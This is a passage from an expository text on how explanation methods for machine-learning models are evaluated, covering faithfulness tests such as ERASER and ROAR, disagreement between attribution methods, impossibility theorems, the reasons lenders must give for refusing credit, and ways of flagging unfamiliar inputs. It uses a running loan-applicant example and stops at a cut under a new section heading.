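For text, the usual tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. An explanation here is a set of words r taken from the input x, and m is the model's probability for the class it predicted. The two scores are:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

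sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means the model became much less confident without the chosen words. A low sufficiency score means the chosen words alone gave nearly the original probability. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a higher score means the words are less sufficient.

If the explanation for the loan applicant is "income", its sufficiency score is 1 − 1 = 0, which is ideal, but its comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, which is as bad as choosing her age. If the explanation is "income and debt", sufficiency stays at 0 and comprehensiveness rises to 1/4. So an explanation scores better on comprehensiveness when it lists every redundant reason, although one is enough for an ideal sufficiency score.

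An attribution scores every word instead of selecting some, so the benchmark has to set a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also test a random ranking, because the results depend on the model and mean little on their own. One of the methods they test is LIME, which fits a simple model to the real model's outputs on altered copies of the input. On a task of checking claims against source texts, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.212, against 0.034 for random scores. Attention weights, which the network computes as part of processing the text, got 0.037, barely better than random.

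The attention weights did much better at matching human judgement. On reports of clinical trials, their agreement with the passages people had marked was 0.506, compared with 0.014 for both LIME and random scores. Yet the attention weights' comprehensiveness on that task was −0.002. This suggests that an explanation can highlight what a person would highlight without showing what the model used. I wouldn't rely on the clinical-trial result alone, because that network was poor at its task, and DeYoung and colleagues note that rankings for weak models barely differ from random ones on these scores.

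### Retraining after removal

If a model does badly on an image with holes in it, the holes themselves may be the cause. Hooker and colleagues addressed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by retraining the model after each removal. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), ranks the inputs of every example by claimed importance, removes the top share from the whole data set, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy. They repeat the training five times for each method and each share removed. If the ranking was good, the new models should do much worse.

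In a check on artificial data, ROAR behaved as intended. Accuracy didn't fall until ROAR began removing the informative features, after 75% of the inputs were gone. But Hooker and colleagues note that if several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

Suppose the bank also records job titles, and that a job title always reveals whether someone's income is low. The bank's model uses income and ignores the job title. If we remove income and retrain, the new model can use the job title instead and be just as accurate. Under ROAR, income would then appear not to matter, although the original model relied on it. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that ROAR measures a series of new models, so it mostly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the data set. This is useful, but it doesn't answer the rejected applicant's question about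 the original model.

Retraining can also leak information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If an explanation method blanked out income only for people the bank had rejected, a new model could learn that a blank means rejection. Its accuracy would then stay high because the method had found something important.

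A more recent paper, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), reports a persistent bias towards blurriness in ROAR and in a variant called ROAD, so a heat map may score well partly because it is blurry. This matters because many papers have used ROAR to compare methods, and others have built new measures on it. There is still no agreed replacement, and a 2025 review by Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on which metrics are appropriate.

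### Comparison with known weights

Another option is to explain a model whose workings we already know. A logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight, adds up the weighted values, and turns the total into a probability. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) treat the weights as the correct answer and check how many of an explanation's top features are also top features by weight. They call this feature agreement. Rank agreement is stricter, since a feature must also be in the same position in both lists.

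The benchmark also includes the prediction gap, a score that can be computed without known weights. It measures how much the prediction changes when the features identified as important in an explanation are perturbed, so higher is better. The results below are for a logistic regression on HELOC, a credit data set, averaged over 1,000 cases.

| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Prediction gap |
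|---|---|---|---|
| random scores | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.076 |
| plain gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |

SHAP scores barely better than random on one measure and worse than random on another, but the comparison is not entirely fair. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. In a logistic regression, the gradients are proportional to the weights, so plain gradients get a perfect score almost by definition. SHAP instead measures how much a feature's actual value moved a given prediction away from the average.

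For example, suppose a bank computes risk as 3 × income shortfall + 1 × debt, with both features scaled so that the average applicant has 0. An applicant has a shortfall of 0.2 and a debt of 2. By weight, income is three times as important as debt, but her income shortfall added only 0.6 to her risk, while her debt added 2. OpenXAI would mark an explanation that put debt first as wrong, though it is arguably the better answer to "why was I refused?". The prediction gap doesn't show which ranking is better, because perturbing features around their current values also tests the model's sensitivity more than the contribution of those values.

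Another problem with artificial data is that a model trained on them may not use the features that determine the known answers. If A and B determine the answer but C and D are correlated with them, an accurate model may rely on C and D, and a correct explanation of it will look wrong. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by making the features independent and dividing the data into well-separated clusters, each with its own weights. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the known explanation. But the data are unlike most real records, in which features such as income and job title are correlated.

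### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by interviewing 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

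The team then compared six methods on several models and four data sets. One data set, COMPAS, has seven features about criminal defendants and a label for their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods agreed more on which features were in the top five, but this is a weak test because two random sets of five out of seven features share 71% of their members on average. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit data set with 20 features, and more still on news text, where for most pairs fewer than 10% of the top features were in the same position.

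For images, LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings of large patches had a correlation of 0.90 (KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP), but the correlation was only 0.001 when two gradient methods ranked individual pixels.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the instance. Agreement between the two pairs was poor. We would expect this if the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures something closer to contribution, as with the weights of 3 and 1 above. But a data scientist who sees only two bar charts can't tell whether they differ because the methods measure different things or because one of them is wrong.

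Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons were about the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent the paper was, and another third were about whether the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve the conflict, and 14% suggested measuring fidelity. The paper reports that 86% of people used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, but that figure comes from these 14 people, so it is only a rough indication.

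*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the model's training objective, so that engineers can control how much the methods disagree. This could help if the resulting model is simpler to explain. But two methods can agree on a wrong ranking, so agreement alone doesn't show that either is right.

### What some attributions cannot tell us

A user might hope to read off from an attribution what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large class of methods this can be no better than guessing. The class includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Its members satisfy two conditions:

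- Completeness: as with Shapley values, the scores add up to the total change in the prediction, here starting from the average over some baseline, such as the training data.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

The problem arises even in a model whose only feature is income. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 0.5 probability of approval, and its average over the training data is also 0.5. By completeness, her income must get a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, whether the probability rises or falls with income around her current income. If the model gave lower probabilities to people with very different incomes, so that the average fell to 0.3, her score would become 0.2 even though the model's behaviour near her income hadn't changed.

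The theorem extends this to models with many features. It treats the user as testing two hypotheses about the model against each other, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising this feature lowers it". Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the test is right when each hypothesis is true, measured on the model where the test does worst. For complete and linear methods, the two rates add up to at most 1, a total that a coin flip also achieves.

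The result holds only if the feature varies continuously (or at least takes more than a few values), the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of possible models is rich enough for their behaviour to vary freely away from the instance. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models don't. The loan model is also excluded, because its conditions are yes/no. The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions may still be informative for the models people actually train.

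Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks, ten on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. The networks were small by today's standards, though there is no obvious reason larger ones would be easier.

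*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. As a partial solution, it proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

The more general way out is to ask a precise question and test it directly. If we want to know whether the model responds to a feature, we can change the feature and look. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for models whose output can't change too abruptly, n random queries will detect a real effect with probability of at least

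1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect we care about, δ is how far we vary the feature, and L is the steepest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries detect an effect of a single feature at least 92% of the time, and the test never reports an effect that isn't there. The cost rises exponentially when features have to vary together. For ten features, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. That is affordable for many models, but the answer covers only the question asked and doesn't provide a general ranking.

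### How readers judge importance

Even a correct ranking can fail if people misread it. The results of a controlled experiment with 122 participants suggested that IME's explanations improved people's understanding of the model. This is encouraging, but people can understand a model better and still misjudge which condition mattered most in a particular case.

Rules may be harder to judge because they have no numbers attached. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, collected about 3,000 judgements of how plausible different rules were. They found no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains a weak preference for longer ones. They connect this to biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more likely than A alone. A reader with this bias might find "income is low and age is under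 30" more convincing than "income is low", even if the model ignores age.

People also disagree with each other about what matters. When DeYoung and colleagues had several annotators mark the evidence in the same texts, agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across data sets, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is fairly high, but the annotators were marking evidence for the right answer, which is easier to agree on than a model's reasons.

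### Telling an applicant why she was refused

The choice between rankings has practical consequences in US credit law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that her score was too low isn't enough. The stated reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, not merely plausible ones.

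The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one way to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose she got 20 points for income and 30 for debt:

| Comparison group | Average points for income | Average points for debt | Her largest shortfall |
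|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | 40 | 55 | debt (25 points) |
| applicants at or just above the pass mark | 45 | 50 | income (25 points) |

If the letter gave only one reason, that reason would be her debt under one method and her income under the other, even though the application and scoring system were the same. Someone who uses SHAP to choose the reasons faces a similar choice when setting the baseline, though that choice is easier to overlook.

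With the original loan model, a lender that relied on EXPLAIN would have no reasons to give the applicant, since both of her conditions score 0. A letter that mentioned only her low income would be true, but the lender would still refuse her if she raised her income and applied again. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, argue that an explanation meant to help a loan applicant should contain no false positives, meaning that acting on the listed features should change the outcome. The principal reasons for a refusal need not meet that standard. To meet it, her letter would have to list both conditions and say that both must change.

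An explanation method may also rank conditions less accurately for some groups than for others. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared the quality of explanations across groups such as men and women, and found that gaps were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were among the methods more prone to these gaps. A lender that uses one method for everyone could therefore give some groups less accurate reasons, and an average score over all applicants would not reveal this.

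## Whether an explanation warns that a case is unfamiliar

An explanation does well on the novelty criterion if it flags a novel instance or raises no alarm about an ordinary one. An instance is novel to the extent that it lies far from the training distribution, the pattern of feature values, singly and in combination, in the data the model learned from. Novelty therefore depends on the instance and the data, not on the explanation. For example, a bank's letter can give an applicant the right reasons for her refusal but do poorly on this criterion because it omits that the bank has no record of anyone like her.

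Far from the training data, according to *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, the model may be inaccurate and the explanation may be useless. It is easy to see why the model might go wrong. To see why the explanation might too, suppose the bank's training data contained nobody with both a low income and high debt, perhaps because such people never applied. The other three groups are equally common. Two simple models fit these data perfectly:

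| Income | Debt | Share of training data | Model A: reject if either condition holds | Model B: reject if exactly one holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | 0 | reject | approve |
| low | not high | 1/3 | reject | reject |
| not low | high | 1/3 | reject | reject |
| not low | not high | 1/3 | approve | approve |

Both models fit the data equally well, so the learning method determines which one the bank gets. If it gets Model B, the rule "if income is low, the model rejects" has a precision of 1 on the records the bank can check. But Model B approves applicants with both conditions, so the rule is false for them.

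### An extreme value, a new combination and an ordinary mistake

Novelty is a reason to check a prediction, but it is only weak evidence that the prediction is wrong. The model rejects the applicant whose debt is fifty times larger than any in the training data, and we can be fairly sure that she would have defaulted. The prediction is right, but she is still novel, because the bank's records couldn't have shown that the pattern would continue that far. A warning about her is correct, even though acting on it would only take up the loan officer's time.

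Her distance from the training data also depends on how we measure it. It is enormous in euros, but may be zero when measured by the loan model's own conditions. An applicant aged 102 with ordinary finances is far from the training data in a feature that the model ignores. He needs no warning if we only want to know how the model behaves, but he does if we want to know whether to trust the prediction, since the data can't show whether age matters at 102.

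The applicant with both conditions in the table above is novel in a different way, because only the combination is new. A third of the applicants in the training data have a low income and a third have high debt, so a check that looks at one feature at a time would not flag her as novel. The definition therefore has to include combinations, which makes novelty much harder to measure because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of features.

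Suppose a model approves a loan applicant with an ordinary income and ordinary debt, and the bank has already lent to a thousand people like him. He then loses his job and defaults. The model was wrong, but a novelty warning would have been a false alarm, because the case was not novel. So we can't judge a warning by whether the particular prediction turned out to be right.

### Confidence, noise and news

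Suppose a model predicts that three loan applicants each have a 4% chance of defaulting. The training data contain 1,000 people like the first applicant, of whom 40 defaulted, and 25 people like the second, of whom one defaulted. They contain nobody like the third, and the model reached 4% by extending a trend. If we treat similar borrowers as a random sample, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points for the first applicant and 3.9 for the second. We can't calculate a standard error this way for the third because we have no similar borrowers to use as a sample.

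The first applicant may still default, and because this uncertainty is noise in the outcome, more data of the same kind wouldn't tell the bank whether he will be one of the 4%. More data would help with the third applicant, who would stop being novel once the bank had lent to a few hundred people like her.

The model's reported confidence is the same for all three, so it can't distinguish between them. It can also be high when the model has no basis for its prediction. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cite an experiment in which just rotating a handwritten digit could make a neural network assign it to another class with high confidence.

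*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the difference between unfamiliar input and low confidence with a program that identifies bird species. A picture of an apple is outside the program's domain. The program is designed for pictures of birds, but if one is blurry, its confidence may be too low to give an answer.

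The word "novelty" also has an unrelated meaning in this field. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) uses it for information that the reader does not expect. They reviewed 29 papers and put novelty on the same scale as plausibility and agreement with the reader's prior beliefs. They argue that some surprise makes people more engaged, but that people will probably dismiss reasons that are too unexpected. One of their sources for this meaning is the survey by Carvalho and colleagues, which also adopted the older list of nine properties, so the two meanings are easy to confuse.

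The second meaning comes partly from research on how people explain things to each other. *Human-friendly Explanations*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, draws on a large survey by Miller and reports that people prefer abnormal causes, meaning unlikely ones that happened anyway. In its example, students who give a presentation pass the course automatically unless the teacher decides to ask them questions. A student who hasn't studied has a 10% chance of answering them. If the teacher questions 95 students in 100 and this student fails, we would blame his lack of study. If the teacher questions only 2 in 100, the better explanation is that the teacher happened to test him.

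However, an abnormal cause doesn't make a case novel. With records of 10,000 students, about 200 would have faced questions even in the second scenario, and a model could learn plenty from them. A case can also be novel when its explanation is unsurprising. A loan officer would expect to read "Rejected because debt is high" about someone who owes fifty times the highest debt previously recorded.

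The chapter recommends including an abnormal feature value in an explanation whenever it influenced the prediction, even if ordinary features influenced it just as much. This would alert a reader to some extreme values, but not to an unusual combination of ordinary values.

### Turning distance into a p-value

The most direct way to warn that a case is unfamiliar is to measure how far it is from the nearest training cases. Suppose that at another bank, borrowers earn between €20,000 and €100,000 a year and always owe about as much as they earn in a year. A new applicant earns €30,000 and owes €90,000. Both figures are within the usual range, but the nearest borrower on record earns and owes about €60,000, roughly €42,000 away on a plot of income against debt.

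To say whether €42,000 is far, the bank needs something to compare it with. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a general way of making this comparison. Applied to distances, it has four steps:

1. Split the past applicants into a training set and a reference set.
2. For each reference applicant, measure the distance to the nearest training applicant.
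3. Measure the same distance for the new applicant.
4. Count the reference applicants who are at least as far away as she is, and calculate

p = (1 + number of reference cases at least as far away) / (number of reference cases + 1)

If 1 of 99 reference applicants is at least as far away, p = (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02. The reference set has to be separate from the training set because anyone in the training set is their own nearest training applicant, at a distance of zero.

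If the new applicant comes from the same population as the reference applicants, she is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking by distance. At most 2% of ordinary applicants will therefore get a p-value of 0.02 or less, however the data are distributed.

Even at a 2% threshold, a bank would expect about 200 false alarms among 10,000 ordinary applicants. If 20 novel applicants also applied and the bank flagged them all, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, still limits the average share of false alarms among the flags, even though p-values that share a reference set are not independent. To use it in this example, the bank would need far more than 99 reference cases, because 99 cases can't produce a p-value below 0.01.

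The dependence makes some standard procedures unreliable. Fisher's combination test, for example, pools many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. When both sets are large and there are three times as many new cases as reference cases, a version meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 20.5% of the time.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the reference sets a bank might have drawn. With 99 reference cases and a cut-off of 0.02, about 9% of banks would have a true false-alarm rate above 4%, twice the intended rate. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values whose guarantee holds for at least a chosen share of users, such as 95%, but these sometimes detect fewer real outliers.

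*ConfHit* (2026) builds on the same formula to give guarantees for computer-generated designs. It also requires the new case and the reference cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the bank opens a branch in a poorer town, the new applicants may not be exchangeable with the reference cases, and many could get low p-values at once. That might be a useful alarm, or a nuisance if the bank already knows about the change. Extensions exist for some shifts of this kind.

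The formula accepts any score, so the p-value is only as informative as the distance behind it. Distance depends on units, so recording debt in cents would make debt far outweigh income. Irrelevant features can also obscure the important ones. Suppose two applicants differ by three standard deviations in both income and debt, which adds 9 + 9 = 18 to their squared distance. If the bank also records 98 unrelated features that follow bell curves, these add about 196, give or take 28 from one pair of applicants to the next, which makes the 18 from income and debt hard to detect.

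A p-value doesn't show what is unusual about the applicant either. The bank could also show the nearest case on record. A loan officer who saw a borrower with €60,000 of income and €60,000 of debt next to one with €30,000 of income and €90,000 of debt would quickly understand the problem.

### Finding no familiar part

A different approach is to build the model so that its explanation is empty when nothing in the instance is familiar. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, describe an image classifier of this type, which works as follows:

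1. It divides an image into a grid of small patches.
2. It computes how strongly each patch matches each of several hundred prototypes, which are visual parts learned from the training images, such as a type of ear. For each patch, the matches add up to 1.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the strongest match anywhere in the image. This is the prototype's presence score, between 0 and 1.
4. It calculates a score for each class:

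score of class k = sum over all prototypes d of (weight of d for k) × (presence of d)

No weight is negative, and more than 99% are zero. The explanation consists of the prototypes that contributed to the score and the places in the image where the model found them.

Suppose a breed of cat has weights of 10 and 8 on two prototypes and none on the others. If the presence scores for those two prototypes in a photo are 0.9 and 0.8, the breed's score is 10 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.8 = 15.4. For a photo of a car, the presence scores might be 0.01 and 0.02, which would give a score of 0.26. When every class scores near zero, the model abstains, which Nauta and colleagues translate as "I haven't seen this before".

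Most classifiers can't abstain this way because they convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Scores of 0.12, 0.65 and 0.21, for example, become 0.26, 0.45 and 0.29, so weak evidence for every class can turn into moderate confidence in one of them. PIP-Net makes this conversion only during training.

An image can score near zero even though the matches for every patch have to add up to 1. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), which works out guaranteed explanations for models of this family, notes that each match uses up part of a patch's fixed total. The version trained on pets has 768 prototypes, but only about 172 of them have any weight for a class. A patch showing a car wheel can match one of the others or spread its total thinly across many. It does not have to, though, and a bird's feathers might well match a prototype for fur.

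To test the warnings, Nauta and colleagues set a threshold for each class so that the model accepted 95% of images of the kind it had learned from. They then counted how many images of other kinds it accepted.

| Model learned from | Pets wrongly accepted | Birds wrongly accepted | Cars wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| pets | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| birds | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

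The model rejects most unfamiliar images and, by design, 5% of familiar ones. But a car is an easy case for a model trained only on pets. A cat of a breed it wasn't trained on would be harder to reject, because its ears and fur would match familiar prototypes.

PIP-Net can also miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. Its score doesn't depend on how often a part appears or where parts are relative to each other, so a cat with three eyes could score like any other cat. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) notes in its description of the method that prototypes can only add evidence for a class. A strange object next to a familiar one therefore cannot directly lower the score.

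Readers also need to recognise the parts. On bird images, the ten patches that best matched a PIP-Net prototype showed the same body part about 92% of the time, much more often than in earlier prototype models. But *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which extends PIP-Net so that users can adjust its prototypes, reports that users often find parts with no clear meaning. On a more varied set of images, PIP-Net was also less accurate than an ordinary network of the same type (85% against 91%), though its developers had not tuned it much for that task.

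Some of the benefit may be available without a special model. *Understanding the Extra Ordinary* (2024) takes a trained network and finds the typical ways the network uses concepts to recognise each class. It then measures how far a new prediction differs from these, and uses the result to explain the prediction and identify unfamiliar inputs.

### When foreign images look more likely

Density estimation seems the most natural approach because it models the training distribution directly. A second model learns how likely different inputs are, and the system makes no prediction when the likelihood is too low. The idea goes back at least to 1994, and by 2018 neural networks could estimate the density of whole images.

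Nalisnick and colleagues found that these estimates could rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of dogs, horses, trucks and other subjects. They then compared the likelihoods Glow assigned to new photos from CIFAR-10 and to photos of house numbers, a kind of image it had not been trained on. The scores are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

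| Glow learned from | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| photos of animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, Glow assigned higher likelihoods to images from the dataset it wasn't trained on. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the gap in the first row is about 3,300 bits per image. The likelihoods of the house numbers were higher across the whole distribution, so a few odd pictures didn't cause the gap. Two other kinds of density model had the same problem. But when Glow was trained on house numbers, it did not assign higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles.

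Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap for a restricted version of Glow by the location and spread of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model. For a simpler example, suppose a bank records 100 unrelated features, each following a bell curve and scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Real applicants are unusual in some respects, so their squared distance from the average applicant is about 100, give or take 14. Someone who was exactly average in all 100 features would have a squared distance of 0. The density is highest at that point, although no real applicant is near it.

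The distance method would also miss this person. She is about 10 units from a typical applicant, while two typical applicants are about 14 units apart, so she is closer to the training data than most applicants are to each other. Yet she doesn't resemble any of them, so whether she is novel depends on what we mean by "far".

One remedy is to flag densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low, and the conformal formula can turn such a score into a p-value. This might have caught the images of house numbers, whose likelihoods were clearly higher than normal. It would still miss unfamiliar images whose likelihoods fell in the normal range. Nalisnick and colleagues advised against relying on these density estimates to recognise familiar inputs until researchers understood them better.

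### Part of the explanation or a separate detector

Researchers disagree about whether the warning belongs in the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues treat it as context, separate from the explanation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues similarly list the model's certainty as an aspect of the system rather than of the explanation, though they concede that there is no proven way to compute certainty yet.

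Keeping the warning separate from the explanation has practical advantages. The method of Bates and colleagues can wrap any detector, so a bank could use the same one for every model and every type of explanation. It also gives a known rate of false alarms. A separate detector can use features that the model ignores, which is the only way to flag the applicant aged 102. In PIP-Net, by contrast, the prediction, the explanation and the warning all depend on the same prototypes, so if the model confuses feathers with fur, all three will be wrong.

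However, an applicant or loan officer who gets a confident-looking rule may never see the output of a separate detector. A warning built into the explanation can also be more informative, because it can show which familiar parts were missing.

Whether novelty affects an explanation's quality depends largely on the type of explanation. "Hiding her income would not change the prediction" describes one prediction, and anyone can check it by running the model. It is true or false regardless of how familiar the applicant is, so a separate warning is enough. Rules and surrogates cover more than one prediction. A rule's precision and a surrogate's fidelity are usually measured on familiar cases, and the results may not hold for a novel one. With Model B, the rule about low income passed every test the bank could run and was still wrong about the applicant with both conditions. Novelty therefore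 affects the quality of these explanations, and leaving it out overstates how well the bank has tested them.

The NIST report by Phillips and colleagues goes further than recommending a warning. One of its four principles for explainable systems, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended and only when it is confident enough in its output. The other three are that it should give reasons, that its intended users should understand them, and that the reasons should correctly reflect how it reached its output. Under the knowledge limits principle, the bird program should respond to the picture of an apple by saying that it found no bird and therefore can't give an answer. The report calls this reply "both an answer and an explanation".

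A refusal to predict gives stronger protection than a warning because nobody can overlook it. But it discards correct predictions, such as the rejection of the applicant with the extreme debt. Somebody still has to decide about the applicants for whom the system makes no prediction. If they mostly come from groups that rarely applied in the past, they may wait longer than everyone else.

The principle also covers novelty and low confidence together. Grouping them makes sense for deciding when to refuse, but users need to respond to them differently. A user whose photo of a bird is too blurry for the bird program can take a sharper one, but no photo of the apple will help.

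Phillips and colleagues treat errors in a model and use of the model beyond its limits as the two main sources of model risk. They add that describing those limits is also risky, because the description can reveal how the system works, especially when combined with other explanations.

### Whether heat maps look different on foreign inputs

Most attribution methods don't explicitly warn that an input is unfamiliar, but they might do so unintentionally if the attributions looked strange. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested something close to this on 15 methods in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020).

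They took pictures of clothing and computed attributions for them with a model that had learned from such pictures. They then computed attributions for the same pictures with models that had learned from other things: handwritten digits, birds and dogs, or a large collection of general photos. If attributions reveal unfamiliarity, the maps from the foreign models should look different. The team compared the maps in two ways, by how similar they looked and by how well the rankings of the pixels agreed. On both scales, 1 means identical and values near 0 mean no resemblance. These are the averages over 190 pictures for some of the methods, comparing the clothing model with the digit model:

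| Method | Visual similarity | Agreement in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| plain gradients | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.41 | 0.034 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 |

For plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the maps looked fairly similar even though the rankings were unrelated. Someone looking at such a map could easily conclude that the case is familiar to the model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise caution about judging these maps by eye, especially for images. The resemblance was weaker for LIME and KernelSHAP, and it varied with the foreign model. For example, the visual similarity for plain gradients fell to 0.57 with the general-photo model.

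The low agreement in ranking is of little use as a warning, because detecting it requires a second model that has learned from the right kind of data, and anyone who had that model would simply use it instead. The experiment also changes the model and keeps the picture the same, whereas a bank has one model and many different applicants. The bank would need to know whether the model's attributions for a novel applicant differ from those for ordinary applicants. The clothing experiment suggests that an obvious difference is unlikely for images, but it doesn't measure this directly.

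### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study in which 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and attribution maps from one of three methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. Some models were sound and others had a deliberate fault. In one condition, the dogs were from breeds that were not in the model's training data.

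Participants declined to recommend the model that faced unfamiliar breeds because its labels were wrong, not because the attributions looked odd. This isn't very surprising. A model that has no label for a breed can only give a wrong one, and anyone who knows dogs will see the mistake, so the participants didn't need a warning from the explanation.

The same study also tested a different fault, in which a model learns to tell animals apart by their backgrounds. One of the paper's test networks did this when every bird in its training pictures appeared against sky and every dog against bamboo. When participants judged a model with this fault, most noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they were unsure what to make of it. The median rating was 2 with two of the methods and 3 with the third, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model, and some people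 still recommended the faulty model. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. So people can see that an attribution is strange and still not act on it, at least when the predictions look fine.

These results may not carry over to tasks where people can't check the answer. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have relied on the labels because the labels were dog breeds, and that people without knowledge of the task might behave differently. A loan officer, for example, can't tell by looking at an applicant whether a rejection is a mistake. The officer might therefore pay more attention to the explanation, which could help them or make them easier to mislead. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' 2018 experiment on how well people identify a model's mistakes used house prices, which are closer to the loan officer's situation.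 The dog study also can't show whether attributions helped or hurt participants, because all of them saw attributions.

Other experiments suggest that attributions alone may not help much. In a 2020 study of image classification by Alqaraawi and colleagues, heat maps improved people's understanding of the model but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. Two more studies from the same year cast doubt on whether attributions help people find a model's errors.

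None of this work tests an explicit warning on its own, and neither did the factory inspection study. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cautions that current tests might not transfer to real-world use, and proposes a shared collection of faulty models and data sets with planted traps. To test how explanations handle novelty, the collection would need unfamiliar cases where the model's answer looks reasonable. Researchers could then give one group the explanation with a warning and another the same explanation without it, and count the model's mistakes each group catches and the correct predictions it rejects.

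## Importance scores that rely on unrealistic inputs

An ordinary applicant can still get an explanation that depends on novel cases. Perturbation methods score a feature by hiding it, and since most models can't run with a missing value, these methods replace the applicant's income with other incomes. Some of the resulting applicants may resemble nobody in the training data, so the score for income rests partly on predictions that the model never learned to make. A novelty check on the original applicant won't catch this, because only the altered versions are unusual.

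### Two ways to fill in a hidden value

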